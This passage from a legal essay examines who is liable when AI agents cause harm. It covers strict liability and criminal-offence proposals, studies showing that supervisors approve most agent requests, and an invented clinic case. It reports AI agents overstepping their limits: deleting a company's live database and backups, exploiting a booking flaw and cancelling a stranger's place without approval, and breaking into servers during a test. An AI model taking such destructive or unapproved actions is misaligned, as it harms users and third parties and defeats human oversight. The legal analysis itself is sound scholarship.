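Some legal scholars would change the rules more radically. Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals and would make developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause (summarised in Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

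Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages for accidents that could have been far worse. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its assets, so the prospect of being sued for one gives it too little reason to be careful. Weil would recover the difference through smaller accidents. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay only $50 billion. The system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. The calculation would be:

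- expected harm that the developer could never pay for: 1/1,000 × ($1,000 billion − $50 billion) = $950 million
- punitive damages for the minor accident: $950 million ÷ 1/10 = $9.5 billion

The main difficulty is that juries have no reliable way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident cost $10 million, the award above would be 950 times the compensation. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would raise fewer constitutional problems and leave insurers to estimate the probability, though they have no data on such catastrophes either.

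Slabe has some sympathy for strict liability in civil law, but worries that it would discourage useful work, since AI has a very wide range of benefits, whereas society loses little if fewer companies transport nuclear waste. Weil's side can reply that a developer with a valuable product can afford to pay for the harm it does, and that under a negligence rule the victims of a careful developer get nothing. American strict liability for dangerous activities generally covers only injury and physical damage, so a legislature would have to extend it to financial losses before it helped a company whose servers an agent had broken into.

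### Judging agents without a guilty mind

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge an AI agent's actions by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that it intended their foreseeable results. Courts would then not have to look for a mental state in a machine. The people and companies that build and use agents would be responsible for meeting those standards.

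If a trading system had taught itself to spoof, a court could ask whether a reasonable trader would have placed and cancelled those orders. Like Jonathan Mance's test in *Quoine*, this approach suits a contract dispute better than a serious crime. Ayres and Balkin can answer that a person chose to use a risky agent, but that choice is often merely careless.

According to Slabe, Mihailis Diamantis proposes that the law treat an AI system's conduct as a firm's when the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does, much as the law treats an employee's conduct. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee," as Paul Ohm does in an exercise, would then come close to describing the law.

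Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would make no difference to its guilt. A defender of Diamantis could say that the same is true of employees' crimes under American federal law, and that prosecutors and judges consider safeguards when deciding on charges and sentences. Slabe's other objection, that a pattern may be expensive and difficult to prove, is harder to answer because investigators would need to examine thousands of an agent's actions. The test of control and benefit also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since OpenAI had lost control of the agents and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

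### A crime of failing to prevent harm by AI

Slabe proposes a new corporate offence that would not require proof of intent. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a certain threshold. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover a test like OpenAI's. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

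Slabe's proposal is modelled on a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe argues that the company should have to prove its precautions because it has the evidence. This was true of Uber in Tempe and is true of OpenAI. Slabe's American precedent is the federal offence of wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024.

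Critics will say civil penalties could achieve much the same thing without reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial. Slabe thinks a conviction does more than a civil penalty because it publicly condemns the conduct and lets a court put the company on probation and supervise its reforms. The Flight 447 case supports part of that argument, since there were appeals even though the fines were tiny. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. But a company can't know in advance which precautions a jury will consider reasonable, and a missing safeguard tends to look obvious after an accident.

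A more serious weakness is that Slabe's proposal covers only developers. An airline or hospital that bought an agent and gave one employee 200 decisions an hour to approve would commit no offence, because it did not develop the system. If the agent caused an accident, the developer could be prosecuted and would try to prove due diligence by pointing to its instructions on human oversight. If the proposal also covered deployers, a court could examine whether the employee had any real chance of catching the mistake.

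## Who would answer when a supervised AI agent causes harm

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent was working on a test copy of the system and used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the company's data. The same command destroyed the backups on that volume. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed Cursor's agent and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, the deletion took nine seconds.

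Railway recovered the data within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway used to carry out such delete commands immediately, with no way to undo them, but has since changed this. If the data had stayed lost, the rental businesses would have had the simplest claims, because they had contracts with PocketOS and PocketOS had chosen to use the agent. PocketOS could then have made claims against Railway and the makers of the agent and the model. Each would probably have replied that PocketOS should have kept a separate backup.

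Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant in August to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw, booked classes months beyond the gym's normal limit, and cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the assistant couldn't reverse it.

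The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* recounts an argument over who was at fault. The security researcher Florian Roth pointed out that the user, Andrew, had asked whether the agent could move him to first place, although the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. But ABC News, which broke the story, reported that the first cancellation came before he asked. If so, he had no guilty knowledge of that cancellation. A later request would look worse if he already knew how the agent was removing people from the list.

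### How much a supervisor catches

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure means little by itself because most requests are harmless. In a test Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

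Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review commands badly, because it published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had nothing at stake. An engineer protecting an employer's database would presumably look harder, but even one who caught four times as many dangerous commands would still approve almost half of them.

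Independent research also found that people approve AI agents' actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61 percent. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The results are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

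People without a software background also let agents go beyond their instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 excessive actions, or 40 percent. Those who instead set rules in advance for matters such as spending and deleting let through even more. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and they usually gave it.

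An agent's requests for approval can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

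Agents also take many actions between human decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made only about a fifth of the decisions on how to carry out the work. Experts' instructions led to about 12 actions and novices' to about five, so the people best able to judge the agent's work let it take the most actions per instruction. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users granted more freedom as they gained experience, moving from approving each action to monitoring.

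### What an approval proves

An approval can show knowledge, carelessness or neither, depending on what the supervisor saw and understood.

A person who approves a request to delete live patient records has acted knowingly if they read and understood it, but not if they clicked "yes" without reading it. Wilful blindness usually won't substitute for knowledge in the second case, because after 200 harmless requests most people expect the next one to be harmless too.

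Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A prosecutor could therefore show that many careless supervisors knew of problems with agents. But general awareness that agents sometimes delete things is weak evidence of recklessness. The owner of the dogs in *Knoller* had about 30 warnings about her own animals. An engineer who turned off permission requests the day after their agent tried to delete live data would be much closer to her position.

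Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care. A defence lawyer would show the jury Anthropic's experiment and argue that a mistake made by 86 percent of testers can't be gross. The prosecution could answer, as in the Tempe case, that a common failing may still be unreasonable. But Rafaela Vasquez had set out her phone before she drove off, while a tired engineer who approves an agent's harmful action may only have done the job as the employer designed it. On this evidence, many such approvals would probably count as ordinary carelessness and few as crimes.

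An approval may show no fault if the request displayed a routine command and hid its effect, because a careful person would have approved it too. A supervisor can refuse whatever they don't understand, but someone who did so consistently would get little use out of the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns against reading a long run of approvals as the user's settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A court should be equally cautious about what it infers from a log full of approvals.

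### The supervisor

A supervisor who approves each action is the easiest to sue, though the victim must show that a reasonable person would have refused. If the supervisor was at work, the employer will normally have to pay. Criminal charges are unlikely unless somebody dies.

The analogy with drivers and pilots is weakest for a supervisor who monitors. Vasquez had a few seconds in which braking would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. At PocketOS a single command did the damage, and watching made no difference once the agent had sent it. Any claim would have to rest on an earlier mistake, such as leaving the agent running with a powerful token after it had clearly got stuck.

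Someone who only reviews an agent's work afterwards is mainly at risk if there is a second accident. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement gives failure to intervene when errors first emerge as an example of contributory negligence. Contributory negligence reduces the damages of a victim who was partly at fault, so it would matter if a company like PocketOS sued over its own losses. A private individual is less likely than a business to lose money this way, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

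Pilots, doctors and safety drivers also have training and usually a licence, and courts can measure them against other members of their profession, whereas anyone can supervise an agent. A solicitor who uses one must still meet a solicitor's standard, which includes understanding the tool, testing it and checking its output, according to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026). No comparable standard exists for a man using an agent to book a fitness class, so a judge would have to decide what a reasonable amateur does, with hardly any earlier cases to go on.

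### The deployer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It compares the AI to a child. If an adult carelessly gives a child the means to do damage, the child's act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even if it is deliberate. For misuse by a criminal, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a knife manufacturer, which isn't generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision comes between the sale and the injury.

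The comparison works well for a deployer, which chooses the agent's task and permissions much as an adult decides what to leave within a child's reach. Policy also supports it, because nobody can sue the agent. After the PocketOS incident, a firm that gives an agent the power to delete live data will find it hard to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable.

If the deployer relies on approvals, the best evidence against it may be how many requests it sends each person. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised Citigroup, not the trader, for a pop-up that let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings. A court could ask why the deployer didn't require approval only for a few dangerous actions and block the worst ones altogether. Users seem to pay attention when a question deserves it. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, against 3 percent of its individual requests.

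Monitoring offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds, so a deployer would need other safeguards, such as narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups. Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards requires a record, but only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did. In an English court, the missing records could count against the deployer. Mandagere adds that experts may be able to fill some gaps by experiment. They could run the same agent on the same task many times and count how often it deleted something.

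Deployers also use agents to deal with the public, and courts have tended to reject the argument that people should check what the agent tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on the website. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The case matters for its reasoning, since the award was small and a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts.

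A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Search engines have long had limited liability in Germany because they only point to other people's pages, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* reports that the court also rejected Google's defence that users can check the linked sources and know not to trust AI blindly. Google says the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

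That defence was a poor fit because the harm fell on the publishers, who had no way to make strangers check. Deployers of agents will have the same difficulty, since warning Andrew to watch his assistant does nothing for the person who lost a place on the waiting list. The ruling is less useful where the deployer employs somebody to do the checking, because a real check might have prevented the harm. It was also an interim order about false statements, and neither case dealt with an agent that deletes or buys things.

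Checking an AI's work can itself create liability. Under English defamation law, a person who manually reviews an AI's text before publication is liable as an editor, Enyo Law notes. But a business that publishes the text without human review will probably still be liable and, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, will lose several common defences.

No profession or regulator has settled how many approvals one person can handle, or which actions need one. Courts will look to industry guidance and expert witnesses, and the answer may change quickly. The Taskforce thinks a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI, such as an auditor who doesn't use it to look for fraud among a huge number of similar transactions. By the same reasoning, a deployer that relies only on tired people may soon look careless if an automated check would catch far more.

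### The developer

Developers are harder to sue for negligence when the harmful behaviour was learned rather than programmed. Nobody at Cursor or Anthropic wrote an instruction to delete a customer's database, so a court can't examine a programmer's decision to do so, as the court in Singapore could examine Maxime Boonen's choice of price. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggests looking at the training data and at how the developer tested the system. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have had real difficulty predicting the way the system failed. Each published incident weakens that argument because it makes similar failures easier to predict.

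The Taskforce also thinks that the developer of an AI for a particular use may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for human reviewers to detect. Its example is software that reads medical scans, but the description also fits a permission request that hides what a command does. Developers decide what a supervisor sees before approving an action, how easily a supervisor can stop the agent, and whether there is a log to review afterwards, so the part of the design a claimant can challenge depends on the kind of supervision.

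In the United States the claimant would probably allege a defective design, as the Benavides family did against Tesla. The developer's logs could be as damaging as Tesla's record of George McGee's strikeouts. If a developer can see its customers approving 97 percent of requests, many of them within a long session, that is evidence that inattention was foreseeable. Anthropic can reply that it responded by adding an automated check. It still sensibly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a claimant would ask how much protection this offers when testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

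Developers can't easily rely on the learned intermediary rule, because an agent's user may understand less about its commands than its developer does. In England, someone harmed by an agent that is only software would generally have to prove fault.

Criminal charges against a developer are the least likely outcome of an accidental deletion, because nobody at the company intended it. A developer that lied to a regulator about earlier deletions would be much more likely to face charges, as Boeing did over its flight software.

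### An invented case: the clinic's records

In this invented case, an IT company maintains a clinic's patient records using an AI agent licensed from a developer. One of the company's engineers approves 300 of the agent's requests a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours. The engineer approves a command that looks like routine cleanup. The command deletes the records, and the clinic loses $3 million.

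A jury puts 15 percent of the fault on the engineer, 55 percent on the IT company, which is the deployer, and 30 percent on the developer. The clinic is not at fault. The shares are:

- engineer: 15% × $3,000,000 = $450,000
- deployer: 55% × $3,000,000 = $1,650,000
- developer: 30% × $3,000,000 = $900,000

The law then determines who pays. The last row assumes that the deployer and developer are jointly liable, that the clinic collects the full amount from the deployer, and that the deployer's contract caps its recovery from the developer at $120,000.

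| Rule | Engineer pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate shares | $450,000 | $1,650,000 | $900,000 |
| Separate shares, with vicarious liability | $0 | $2,100,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and vicarious liability, with the contract cap | $0 | $2,880,000 | $120,000 |

If each defendant owes only its own share, the clinic depends on the engineer's savings to recover the engineer's share. If the engineer can pay only $50,000, the clinic is $400,000 short. Vicarious liability solves this by making the employer liable for the engineer's share as well as its own.

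The cap makes no difference to the clinic, but it shifts $780,000 of liability from the developer to the deployer. The developer was 30 percent to blame but pays only 4 percent. Caps like this are ordinary business terms, often set at a year's fees, and $120,000 would match a fee of $10,000 a month. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability between the companies that supply and use AI. A small deployer will rarely have the bargaining power to negotiate better terms.

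The clinic never agreed to the cap, so it could sue the developer instead. Under joint liability, the developer would pay the whole $3 million and recover $2.1 million from the deployer, so the developer would bear its full $900,000 share. A well-drafted contract would prevent that by making the deployer reimburse the developer for anything above $120,000. The clinic would also have to persuade a court that lost records are more than a purely financial loss, an obstacle Hugging Face would face too.

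If the clinic's contract also limited the IT company's liability to $120,000, and a court enforced that limit, the clinic would bear most of the loss unless it won its claim against the developer.

### If a patient dies

Suppose the deleted records included a patient's severe penicillin allergy. A doctor at the clinic sees no allergy on the screen, prescribes the drug, and the patient dies. Prosecutors can consider homicide charges, and the contract cap does not affect those charges because companies cannot transfer a conviction by agreement.

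| Defendant | Possible charge | Evidence prosecutors would most need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Negligent homicide in many US states; gross negligence manslaughter in England | The engineer knew the agent could delete live patient records, perhaps from an earlier near miss |
| Deployer | Corporate manslaughter or a health and safety offence in Britain; involuntary manslaughter in France | Managers set the workload or ignored warnings about it |
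| Developer | Involuntary manslaughter in France | The developer knew of similar deletions and was slow to fix them or tell customers |

The prosecution of the nurse RaDonda Vaught is the nearest precedent for charging the engineer, since she also overrode a computer's safeguard. But she then ignored a warning printed on the vial in her hand, while the engineer had only a line of code to read. British drivers will have immunity when a car doesn't need them to watch it. A similar law for agents wouldn't protect the engineer, whose job is to watch the agent.

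In English law, an engineer who approved an AI agent's command without reading it could have a defence to manslaughter. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to examine the inside of a boy's eyes properly and so missed a fatal condition. The court held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly. The engineer's defence would fail if the danger was obvious without reading the command, for example because the agent had already tried to delete patient records that morning. American prosecutors would find this point easier to prove, because criminal negligence depends on what the person should have noticed.

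The deployer is the more natural defendant. Its managers chose to give one person 300 decisions a day and to let an agent delete medical records, so prosecutors wouldn't have to piece together a fault from many small mistakes, as they would have at Uber. British prosecutors could also use health and safety law, under which they wouldn't need to prove that the breach was gross or that it caused the death. That law requires an employer to protect the public from risks its work creates, as far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer has to prove that it did so.

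For any of the homicide charges, prosecutors would have to prove that removing the allergy warning caused the death, and the doctor's mistake makes that harder. A defence lawyer would ask why nobody asked the patient about allergies before prescribing penicillin, or why the clinic had no backup. A court might follow the Paris judges in the Flight 447 case and treat the doctor's mistake as a result of the missing record. A careless prescription doesn't necessarily excuse the people who removed the warning, but it gives a jury a reason to doubt that they caused the death.

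The patient's family would have a simpler civil claim. In England they could rely on any non-delegable duty that the health provider owed the patient. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for a death its negligence causes, although the companies can agree among themselves which of them bears the cost.
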